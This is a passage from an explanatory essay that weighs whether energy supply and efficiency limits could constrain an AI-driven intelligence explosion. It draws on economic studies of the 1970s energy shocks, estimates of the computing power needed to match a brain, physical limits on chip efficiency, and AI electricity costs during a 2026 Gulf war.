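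On one of Nordhaus's measures, productivity growth fell by 0.69 percentage points a year. If energy caused two-thirds of that fall, output per hour in 1995 was roughly a tenth lower than it would otherwise have been. This loss is far larger than Baqaee and Farhi's 0.61%, partly because they counted only the effect of the missing oil, for the world as a whole, while Nordhaus measured two decades of slower improvement in one country. Slower improvement would help a sceptic's case much more, since the Singularity depends on continued improvement.

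But Nordhaus's evidence shows where the slowdown happened more clearly than why. If a pipeline carries less oil with the same staff, its measured productivity falls, even if the staff know how to run it as well as before. Oil was also cheap again from 1986, nearly a decade before productivity recovered. And Nordhaus found an even larger slowdown beginning in the early 1900s, when fuel was becoming more plentiful, so a long productivity slump can happen without an energy crisis.

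### The biophysical objection

Biophysical economists, who study the economy as a system for converting energy and materials, think the cost share is the wrong measure. The physicist Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argued in *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009) that output depends on useful work, meaning the motion, heat and light people get from energy after losses in engines and furnaces. They concluded that useful work explains most of the twentieth-century American growth that other economists attribute to technical progress.

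Resilience's *Is the slowdown in productivity growth a result of energy costs?* quotes earlier research that found output per hour of work in American manufacturing and farming closely followed fuel used per hour of work. In metal mining, physical output per unit of fuel had fallen by 60% since 1939 as miners turned to poorer deposits.

The correlation is real, but it does not separate the effect of energy from the effect of the machines that use it. A worker with a bulldozer moves more earth and burns more fuel than one with a shovel, but somebody had to invent the bulldozer first. Ayres and Warr's measure has a related problem. A better engine gets more useful work from the same fuel, so part of the growth they credit to energy comes from invention.

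If extra energy were worth ten times its price, firms could profit by buying more of it and less of something else, so mainstream economists also ask why they don't. Biophysical economists answer that firms cannot make that exchange, because energy is useful only in a machine designed for it. In other words, they claim that the elasticity is low, and evidence from Hassler and colleagues supports this for the short run. The two sides still disagree about how much inventors can do when they have time and a reason to try.

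### Where inventors turn when energy is expensive

John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested this on American patents from 1970 to 1994. In a 1999 draft, he sorted them into 22 technologies, half for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering waste heat from factories. The published paper covers 11 technologies. He left out foreign and government patents. To allow for changes in how readily people patented their work, he measured each technology's share of all successful applications, dating each application by when it was filed.

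Patenting in most of the draft's 22 fields jumped during the energy crises. It tracked current energy prices most closely, and the match weakened quickly for earlier prices, so inventors responded within a year or two. Popp's main estimate is usually given as a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, so doubling the price of energy eventually raises these technologies' share of patents by a little over a quarter.

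Patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981 (Popp, 1999 draft). Popp used the citations in later patents to estimate how useful each year's inventions were to the inventors who followed, and concluded that research in a field becomes less productive as inventors use up the best ideas. In *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), he adds that most patents have little commercial value and that new technologies spread slowly at first. A jump in patents is therefore an early sign of later energy savings.

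Hassler and colleagues looked for the effect in the whole economy. Their model has two kinds of technical progress, one that saves energy and one that makes workers and machines more productive. They estimated how fast each advanced from data on prices and quantities. Energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, then by 2.54% a year until 2009. The other kind of progress slowed at about the time energy-saving progress sped up.

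With an elasticity as low as 0.02, Hassler and colleagues' measure of energy-saving technology is almost the same as output per unit of fuel, so it would rise if people bought more haircuts and less steel, even without new inventions. They repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but less abrupt change after 1973. The patents Popp studied are useful here because they record inventions directly.

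Together, the two studies give believers in the Singularity a good reply to sceptics. If energy-saving technology improved too slowly, the energy share in the model would rise towards 100%, as in the lower rows of the table. But a rising share makes energy saving more profitable, so researchers switch to it and the share settles. Hassler and colleagues estimate that it would settle at about 7% for fossil fuels, with consumption growing by 1.9% a year, even without a new source of energy. The published version, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), likewise finds that growth can continue even if energy prices rise forever.

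The switch slows other research, because a researcher working on a better boiler is not working on something else. At a 7% share, the model gives about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth in energy saving for every 0.1 points of growth given up elsewhere. However, the model takes the total amount of research as fixed, so it cannot show whether expensive energy reduces research overall. Popp's data do not settle this either. Successful American patent applications fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985 before recovering to 59,032 in 1990. Economists disagree about whether ideas had become harder to find or inventors had become less willing to patent them.

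### Flat energy use and the stagnation thesis

In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and writer on nanotechnology, describes growth of about 7% a year in the energy available to civilisation, going back roughly three centuries to the first steam engines. In the United States, energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. Hall believes this caused much of the technological stagnation that followed. He blames the halt on regulation and public hostility to nuclear power more than on any lack of fuel.

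His best evidence is a comparison of the inventions that mid-century science fiction writers expected with what people got. Most of the inventions that needed little energy, such as pocket telephones, arrived, while most of those that needed a great deal, such as flying cars and cheap space travel, did not. Advisor Perspectives' *How the 1970s Changed the U.S. Economy* (2020) similarly suggests that after the oil shock, innovators could no longer count on cheap, portable energy, which probably changed what they chose to invent.

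Flat energy use may instead have been a result of progress. Americans may have stopped using more energy per person because their machines became more efficient and their economy moved from factories to services.

*Explaining Long-Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* separates these two causes, using data on 35 industries over 39 years. The shift between industries mattered most before the mid-1970s, when it offset a rise in energy use per unit of output within them. After 1980 the shift, including the move to services, explains little of the change. A good deal of it came from greater efficiency, as the average industry used less energy for each unit it produced. The patents and the manufacturing figures also support this conclusion.

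Cheap energy did not revive the old trend either. Oil was cheap for most of the years from 1986 to 2003, yet energy use per person in America stayed roughly flat. Hall can answer that nuclear power would have become even cheaper if governments had let it, and that people cannot buy fuel for flying cars nobody has built. That is possible, but it would mean that regulation caused the stagnation and that flat energy use was one of the symptoms.

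The model above also suggests that more energy by itself would have achieved little. If energy is multiplied by 100 and everything else stays fixed, output rises by 26% with an elasticity of 1, and by only 1.3% with an elasticity of 0.2. Hall would reply that abundant energy leads to new technologies, which no fixed formula can include. He may be right about transport, since aircraft and cars are hardly faster than they were in 1970. But computing is a serious exception. It improved enormously over the same decades while energy use per person stayed flat, and the Singularity depends far more on computing than on transport.

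The evidence supports a narrower version of Hall's thesis. Expensive energy changed the direction of invention after 1973 and may have slowed progress in energy-intensive fields. The evidence does not show that people need ever more energy per person to keep inventing.

### Bottlenecks in growth driven by AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that AI able to automate research could speed up growth and, under some conditions, produce a singularity, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). But growth could also stay modest while machines did almost everything, if some essential tasks remained hard to improve.

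William Baumol observed that spending drifts towards the sectors where productivity grows slowly. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, so its concerts become expensive compared with goods from automated factories. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that US productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and would have risen by about 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 share of the economy.

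Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far automation could raise output when some tasks still need people. If those tasks are a fraction f of the total, the automated tasks become practically free, and all workers move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ). If a tenth of tasks remain and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. The remaining tasks get ten times as much labour, which supplies a factor of ten, and the abundance of everything else supplies another. If a quarter of tasks remain and the elasticity is one-third, output rises only eightfold.

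Energy is a harder bottleneck in one respect, because redundant workers cannot supply it directly, although they or robots could help to build solar farms. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.2, fixed energy limited output to about 2.1 times its starting level. If the economy used its new machines to obtain 20 times as much energy, the limit would rise to about 42. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency alone would raise it to about 21.

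Erdil and Besiroglu think a shortage of an input such as energy or land is unlikely to prevent what they call explosive growth, meaning growth of at least 30% a year, though they warn against being very confident. They estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the power the world uses. Their figure for world use is about double the true one, so there is more room for growth than they suppose. They also estimate that habitable land leaves room for roughly a hundredfold expansion. Output growing 30% a year would expand that much in about 18 years.

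The sunlight figure measures how much energy exists, but the bottleneck depends on how fast people can capture it. If energy-saving technology kept improving by 2.54% a year, a tenfold gain would take about 92 years. At that rate, an economy growing by 30% a year would need about 27% more energy every year if it had no other way to save energy. AI could speed up the search for savings, but owners would still have to replace their old equipment.

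The sceptic's case gets stronger the faster growth is predicted to be. When growth is slow, people have decades to buy better machines, which is why the long-run elasticity is higher. Explosive growth would leave them much less time, so the low short-run figures become more relevant. An economy-wide boom of that kind could run into an energy bottleneck within a few years, even on a planet with abundant sunlight.

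An intelligence explosion inside a few data centres would be less exposed to that bottleneck, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and AI developers could outbid other users for it.

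## How much energy a thinking machine needs

An AI developer can outbid other customers for electricity, but that would not help if one artificial researcher needed more power than a country generates. Estimates of the power a machine needs to match a human brain range from about 10 watts to about 80 trillion watts. The low figure is a little less than the brain uses, and the high figure is four times the world's present energy use. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology a machine would have to copy.

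### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a machine much more intelligent than people would need far more energy than civilisation has, at least on present-day chips. The two neuroscientists estimate its power with what they call the Erasi equation, short for "energy requirement for artificial superintelligence":

power needed = power of one brain × relative inefficiency × group size × superiority

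The relative inefficiency is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work. Stiefel and Coggan put it at 2.7 × 10^13. The group size is 8 billion, because people solve problems together and a superintelligence would have to outdo all of them. The last factor is 3. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, and Stiefel and Coggan assume a superintelligence would surpass people by at least as much.

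12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

That is about 2% of the Sun's output. If the machine only has to surpass one person, the group size is 1 and the answer falls to 9.7 × 10^14 watts, which is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States and nearly 50 times the world's total rate of energy use. Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they invite readers to try other values in the equation.

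The group size is easy to dispute because Good's loop needs only enough artificial engineers to design a better machine, not a substitute for every person on Earth. But the single-brain figure, if correct, would be enough to rule out the loop, so the argument depends on the inefficiency factor.

### The Blue Brain simulation

The factor comes from the Blue Brain Project, a now-disbanded Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of their activity. Each simulated second therefore used about 7.8 billion joules.

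A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, 10,000 times as many as the simulation, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply the simulation's power by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts. They compare this with the brain's 12 watts and conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply the efficiency ratio by 3 × 10^4 and get 2.7 × 10^13.

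The first of those factors is miscalculated, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is about 2.3 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed figure. Correcting it lowers the single-brain estimate to about 2.4 × 10^14 watts, which is still twelve times world energy use.

A more serious problem is that the brain's power cancels out of the equation. The inefficiency factor is the simulation's power divided by the brain's, and the equation then multiplies this factor by the brain's power. The result is the power needed to run the simulation at full speed, about 80 trillion watts per brain, and it would be the same if the brain used 1,000 watts instead of 12. The equation therefore gives the power needed to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, which equals the power needed for thinking only if thinking requires such a simulation.

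The same method gives an odd result when a brain does a computer's work. If a person takes a minute to multiply two numbers on paper, their brain, running at 12 watts, uses 720 joules. An AI chip does such a multiplication for about a trillionth of a joule, which would make computers some 700 trillion times more efficient than brains. That factor is larger than the one Stiefel and Coggan found in the brain's favour. Both figures reflect how much energy one kind of machine needs to imitate another.

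### Matching what the brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimates how much computation a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, whether or not it resembled a brain. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, given the right software. He finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10^21.

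One way to estimate the brain's computing speed is to count how often its synapses, the connections between neurons, are active. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds. If each activation counts as one to ten simple operations, the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second. Carlsmith also tried scaling up from computer models of the retina and the visual cortex, but trusted those results less because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does or how typical the retina is of the rest of the brain.

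According to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the best chips performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule in early 2025. That figure assumes low-precision arithmetic, which AI systems tolerate well, and excludes the energy used by cooling, networking and other equipment in the building. Epoch AI's overview *AI energy use* estimates that chips use about 40% of an AI data centre's power. If the chips also run at about a third of their rated speed, as is common, the data centre gets roughly 10^12 useful FLOP per joule. This is a reasonable round figure for 2026, though the newest chips should do somewhat better.

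| FLOP per second to match one brain | Power for one | A year's electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | Power for a million | Power for 24 billion (three times humanity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 watts | $9 | 10 megawatts | 0.24 terawatts |
| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | $880 | 1 gigawatt | 24 terawatts |
| 10^17 | 100 kilowatts | $88,000 | 100 gigawatts | 2,400 terawatts |
| 10^21 | 1 gigawatt | $880 million | 1,000 terawatts | 24 million terawatts |

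On Carlsmith's central estimate, the machine equivalent of one brain uses as much power as a small electric heater, and a single very large data centre could run a million of them. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is enough to run about 30 million brain equivalents, around three times the number of professional researchers in the world.

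Even under assumptions far more favorable than Stiefel and Coggan's, a machine that meets the original requirement of three times all of humanity would need 24 terawatts, and the world uses about 20. They are therefore right that nobody could power such a machine today. Their claim about a single brain is wrong unless Carlsmith's estimate is too low by a factor of many millions.

Most of the difference between 80 trillion watts and 1 kilowatt comes from the extra computation that the biological detail requires, a factor of more than 400 million. Better chips account for the remaining factor of roughly 200, the efficiency gain of today's data centres over the Blue Brain machine, which managed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule.

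Carlsmith warns against reading his numbers as a forecast of when such machines will exist. Besides computing speed, a machine needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer, and somebody has to create the software. According to Cannell, a single 2021 chip was fast enough for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory. He calculates that developers would need about a thousand chips to hold one such network, which could then run a thousand copies of it at once. Each copy still uses about 1 kilowatt, but the smallest practical installation uses a megawatt.

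Training takes energy too. Thirty years of human experience at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which a data centre could perform with 280,000 kilowatt-hours, or $28,000 of electricity. Present methods learn much less efficiently than people do, and Forethought assumed 10^29 FLOP for a model two generations after GPT-4, the OpenAI system of 2023. At the same energy efficiency, that would take 28 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 3 gigawatts for a year. This is a huge amount for one project, but developers only have to train the model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for.

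### The case for copying the biology

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a thinking machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it would still have to carry out the same amount of computation. The artificial neurons in today's AI add up their inputs and apply a simple formula. A living neuron's response also depends on its shape, its ion channels, the genes it is expressing and a network of chemical signals inside the cell. Even the Blue Brain simulation left out much of this, so Stiefel and Coggan regard their estimate as a lower bound.

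They concede that leaving out the biological detail might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. They do not explain where the 1,000 comes from. Dividing their single-brain figure by 1,000 gives about 970 gigawatts, or 240 after correcting the slip. The corrected figure is a fifth of American generating capacity, which is an absurd amount of power for one mind but no longer physically impossible.

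The dispute is about whether thought depends on all the cellular machinery. If it does, Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. But a neuron also has to stay alive, repair itself and work with unreliable parts, and a chip doesn't need to reproduce any of that. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports a finding by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues that effortful thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest. A resting brain still processes information, so the energy it uses is not all for upkeep. Stiefel and Coggan believe that subtracting the upkeep would make the brain's computing look even more efficient. If some of the machinery is only for upkeep, part of what a faithful simulation reproduces has nothing to do with thinking.

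Coggan still stands by the result of the Erasi equation, which he, Chiel and colleagues repeat in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026). They discuss *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years, and write that energy consumption alone makes the superintelligence it describes "very likely physically impossible" on current chip designs. They also doubt that language models are intelligent in any useful sense, and point out that driving to work, which most adults find easy, has been extremely hard to automate.

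The AI systems running in 2026 are difficult to reconcile with this. They write working software and solve mathematical problems that most specialists cannot. According to Epoch AI, a typical chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. That is about 10,000 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for eight minutes. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate for one second of human thought is 7.7 × 10^13 joules. Long assignments take many queries, and producing one good answer with so little energy does not prove that the machine could do everything its user can. But if useful intellectual work needed anything like the energy in the Erasi equation, no chatbot could answer at all.

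Stiefel and Coggan exclude this kind of evidence by definition, since they do not count text production as proof of human-level intelligence. They can define intelligence that way, but an intelligence explosion needs machines that can do AI research. If text-producing machines can do it, a limit on a richer kind of intelligence would not stop them.

### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information must release heat.

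A box containing a single gas molecule shows why. Let the molecule store one bit: it means 0 in the left half of the box and 1 in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half wherever it started, which a piston can do by slowly squeezing the box to half its volume. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvin, V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work over the whole stroke gives

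W = kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the beginning, so all the work done on it leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. No device can erase a bit with less, because erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder somewhere else.

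One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought converts this to FLOP by counting the bits that each operation discards. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought uses 10 bits per operation. That puts the limit at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, three million times more efficient than the best chips of early 2025.

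At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP per second would take 33 millionths of a watt. All 24 billion brain-equivalents would need less than a megawatt, about as much as a few hundred electric kettles. The Landauer limit allows far too much computation to support the energy argument, so any barrier must come from engineering.

### How much better chips can get

Real switches need much more than the Landauer minimum, because heat jostles electrons and can flip a bit by accident. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At the Landauer minimum, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switching operations a second. To keep accidental flips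 down to one a second, E must be about 44 kT, or about 64 times the Landauer minimum.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how efficient conventional chips can become. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of them. They assume that each reliable switch takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy. They estimate that a 4-bit operation needs at least 30 switches, and up to 3,000 once the chip's control circuits are included. If switching were the only use of energy, a chip could perform about 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule.

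Wires lower the figure further, because sending a signal means charging the wire that carries it, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Transistors have shrunk, but the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has barely changed in one or two decades. Including wires and leaking current, Ho and colleagues put the limit at 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aimed only to get within a factor of ten. They also describe a past forecast that gives some reason for caution: in the early 2000s, industry forecasters expected leaking current to become the main power drain in chips within the decade, but it did not.

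Koomey's law, the regular doubling of operations per joule, has slowed since 2000, and Ho and colleagues put the doubling time at 2.7 years. Epoch AI's more recent figure for AI hardware is an improvement of about 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years and a 29-fold gain in a decade. The power needed to train the largest models has grown faster, doubling every year.

At 40% a year, engineers would use up the 200-fold improvement in about 16 years, around 2039. Nearly three of those years have passed, so a factor of about 75 should remain. That would cut the power a brain-equivalent needs from 1 kilowatt to about 13 watts, close to what a brain uses. The 24 billion brain-equivalents would then need 0.3 terawatts, roughly a tenth of the electricity the world generates now. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, Stiefel and Coggan's most demanding requirement could be met without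 a new kind of computer. If a brain-equivalent takes 10^17 FLOP per second, meeting it would even then require more than the world's entire energy supply.

### Reversible and brain-like hardware

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer discards information. Ordinary logic gates do this all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. A computer made of such gates could finish a calculation, copy the answer and then undo the intermediate steps instead of erasing them.

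Practical reversible chips also recover electrical energy. A conventional chip charges a transistor quickly and then loses the energy as heat. If the circuit moves the charge slowly, most of the energy can return to the supply. In a simple circuit, taking ten times as long cuts the loss about tenfold, but the owner then needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. Since chips cost much more than the electricity they use, few buyers would accept this today. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because they would require substantial redesign, and Stiefel and Coggan doubt they could ever run fast enough.

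Brain-like, or neuromorphic, hardware is designed to reduce a different source of waste, the energy used to fetch data from memory. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for reading a single bit from a computer's main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it. AI developers save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. The brain largely avoids fetching, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it.

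Intel's Loihi 2 chip copies another way the brain saves energy, by computing only when a signal arrives, and the company SpiNNcloud sells machines whose many processors work without a common clock. Some laboratories are trying to compute with small clusters of living neurons. Chiel and colleagues recommend more such research, but admit that most of these methods would save little energy on the chips the industry now uses. Developers have spent years fitting their software to those chips, so a better design has to overcome that advantage as well as work in the laboratory.

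Stiefel and Coggan also expect any solution to come from imitating biology. Their argument therefore only counts against superintelligence on one kind of computer, but in an intelligence explosion, machines are supposed to invent better kinds.

### Cannell's argument about a fast takeoff

Cannell accepts that machines can match the brain with modest energy use, but thinks energy will limit progress after that. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion imagine a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months or less. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers who had just matched it could still improve their hardware a million-fold. Cannell equates this to about two decades of normal progress, which AI engineers might get through much faster. But if the brain is already close to the limit, hardware that matches its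 efficiency can't get much more efficient, leaving little improvement to drive a fast takeoff.

He estimates the brain's distance from the limit mainly from its wiring. He multiplies the total length of its nerve fibres by the least energy he thinks a signal needs per nanometre, and gets between 0.1 and 1 watt. A separate calculation for the synapses gives a similar range. He puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the best any conventional machine of its size could do.

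The claim was controversial enough to inspire a prize contest, and Gietelink Oldenziel calls it radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed to ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), while Cannell's lowest figure for a wire is 10. The comparison suggests that Cannell's minimum comes from packing wires tightly together and is not a law of physics. It does not show that a brain-sized machine could do as well, because a network cable is much thicker than a nerve fibre.

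Others questioned the whole approach because, although a brain may be an efficient way to do what brains do, evolution could have missed a method of reasoning that needs far fewer steps, perhaps because neurons are too slow for long sequences of operations. Cannell answers that AI researchers, who were free to try anything, ended up with networks that resemble the brain's in many ways. This is decent evidence, but only about the methods people have found so far.

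His argument about speed is harder to rebut. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, and a chip's clock is about a million times faster. But each operation takes energy, so an artificial brain that used 10 watts at human speed would use 10 megawatts at a million times that speed. A developer can use a given amount of power to run one very fast mind or many slower ones, but the total amount of thinking stays about the same.

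The sceptic is right that energy sets a limit. At 1 kilowatt each, a billion artificial minds would use a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Cannell thinks the world could support billions of them without dramatically increasing its power production, which seems optimistic for more than one or two billion. On present hardware, a takeoff could produce a workforce comparable to humanity's, but further growth would require better chips or more power stations.

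The usual reply is that this energy use wouldn't matter to whoever pays for it. Cannell estimated that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year for each artificial mind, and a reader answered that this "is nothing" beside the value of a machine that can do a person's job. Another reader compared the brain to a bird, which can travel a long way on few calories. Planes are less efficient, but airlines do well with them because jet fuel is cheap and passengers care about speed.

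Cannell largely concedes the point about cost. He says human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 20-watt brain would use about $18 of electricity a year, so the ratio for a worker who costs $80,000 is nearer to 4,500. Either way, an employer could tolerate a machine that used a hundred times as much energy as the brain it replaced. This argument would begin to fail if matching a brain took 10^17 FLOP per second, because the electricity would then cost about as much as a well-paid professional. At 10^21, the electricity would be too expensive for almost any job.

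The two sides mostly answer different questions. One is whether electricity is cheap enough for a developer to run one more artificial researcher, and on most estimates it is. The other is how many artificial researchers can run at once, which depends on the total supply of electricity. A limit of about a billion artificial researchers would restrain a takeoff only if the takeoff needed more than that. Ten million, as many as there are human researchers, would use 10 gigawatts.

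Greater intelligence does not always take more power. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, presumably had a brain that used about as much energy as anyone else's. Cannell denies that von Neumann's example shows brains could be orders of magnitude more productive, and one exceptional person is weak evidence for that. But Cannell's limit concerns hardware, and he deliberately leaves aside how well a mind uses the operations available to it. If AI systems found better algorithms, they could do more thinking with the same chips and electricity.

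## The price of electricity for AI and the speed of its supply

AI developers can easily afford electricity at today's prices, but getting it to their chips can take years. Writers on both sides of the debate often use evidence about cost to settle arguments about delivery, or the reverse.

### Electricity's share of the cost

An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours if it runs all year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large American customers pay, that electricity costs about $700. The chip, its server and the building cost perhaps $8,000 to $10,000 a year if the owner spreads the purchase price over their working lives. The table uses $9,000.

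| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for a year | Total cost for a year | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $700 | $9,700 | none |
| 16 cents | $1,400 | $10,400 | 7% |
| 40 cents | $3,500 | $12,500 | 29% |
| 80 cents | $7,000 | $16,000 | 65% |

Electricity is also a small part of the price of renting an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the electricity for an Nvidia H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for more than $15,000.

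If the price of electricity doubled, a developer with a fixed budget could afford about 7% less computing. If the developer's computing power normally grows 2.8-fold a year, this would delay it by less than a month. Electricity would have to cost about a dollar per kilowatt-hour to match the cost of the hardware and buildings.

So expensive electricity would do little to slow AI today, but developers may still be unable to get as much as they want. Accelerators cannot run without power, however little it would cost. Once the chips are installed, the elasticity of substitution between them and electricity is close to zero.

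### When intelligence would cost as much as electricity

Sam Altman expects the ratio to change. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicts that the cost of intelligence should "eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". People who repeat the line tend to leave out his condition that the production of data centres has to become automated. He imagines robots that mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

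In the example above, electricity would make up half the total cost only if hardware and buildings became about 13 times cheaper, and 90% only if they became more than 100 times cheaper.

Competition could do part of this without robots. Epoch AI gives the example of an Nvidia chip that sells for $40,000. At Nvidia's profit margins, about $10,000 of that goes to suppliers, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which spends about $5,000 making the chip. If rivals forced the price down to $5,000, the chip would cost one-eighth as much, though the server, network and building would not.

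A less obvious difficulty with Altman's prediction is that it comes true only if chips and buildings become cheaper much faster than electricity does. Nearly all the cost of solar electricity is equipment, so if robots cut the cost of solar panels as quickly as the cost of chips, electricity would still be about 7% of the total. The prediction could come true where power stations burn gas, since they would still have to buy fuel.

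If Altman is right, the price of electricity will matter much more than it does now. If electricity made up 90% of the cost of machine thought, doubling its price would add 90% to the total, compared with 7% today. The sceptic's argument from price is therefore weak today, but it would become stronger as AI hardware became cheaper.

### The war of 2026 as a test

The Iran war also showed how the AI industry copes with an energy shock. The loss of the Gulf's liquefied natural gas, a fifth of world supply, mattered more to data centres than the loss of oil, because many power stations burn gas. Epoch AI reported that by April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. American prices stayed stable because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not get more American gas by offering higher prices.

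The chip factories looked more exposed than American data centres. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan gets between 30% and 40% of its electricity from gas. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of the island's consumption, but its electricity bill of around $3 billion was less than 3% of its revenue. A tenfold price rise would take the bill to roughly 30% of revenue, and TSMC could still make a profit because its operating margins are above 50%. Epoch AI concluded that only a catastrophic shortage would stop chip production, and that even then the Taiwanese government would probably ration other industries first.

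The forecast was less favourable for new data centres in Europe and Asia. Owners would keep existing ones running because they had already paid for the chips, but a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could be enough to stop some planned projects. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure might almost quadruple European gas prices. If electricity prices also quadrupled, the total cost in the example above would rise by 22%.

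The war also posed risks to AI that had little to do with electricity prices. Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. The Gulf states had reportedly promised about $300 billion for AI from sales of oil and gas, which they could no longer ship. Epoch AI thought the loss of this funding might be the war's most important direct effect on AI, but said a deep recession could change that assessment. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says the wider effects are still unknown and might influence where companies build data centres and how they power them.

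In September, months into the disruption, Epoch AI reported that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had been doubling every ten months since mid-2024. The war had not visibly interrupted the growth of the biggest sites, most of them in the United States. This evidence is limited because developers had planned those sites and ordered much of the equipment before the war, and cancelled projects in Europe or Asia would take longer to become visible. So far, though, the forecast of no serious threat to the build-out has held up.

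A fuel shock mainly tests whether developers can afford energy. It provides little evidence about whether they can get grid connections, which American developers were already short of before the war began.

### How much electricity AI uses

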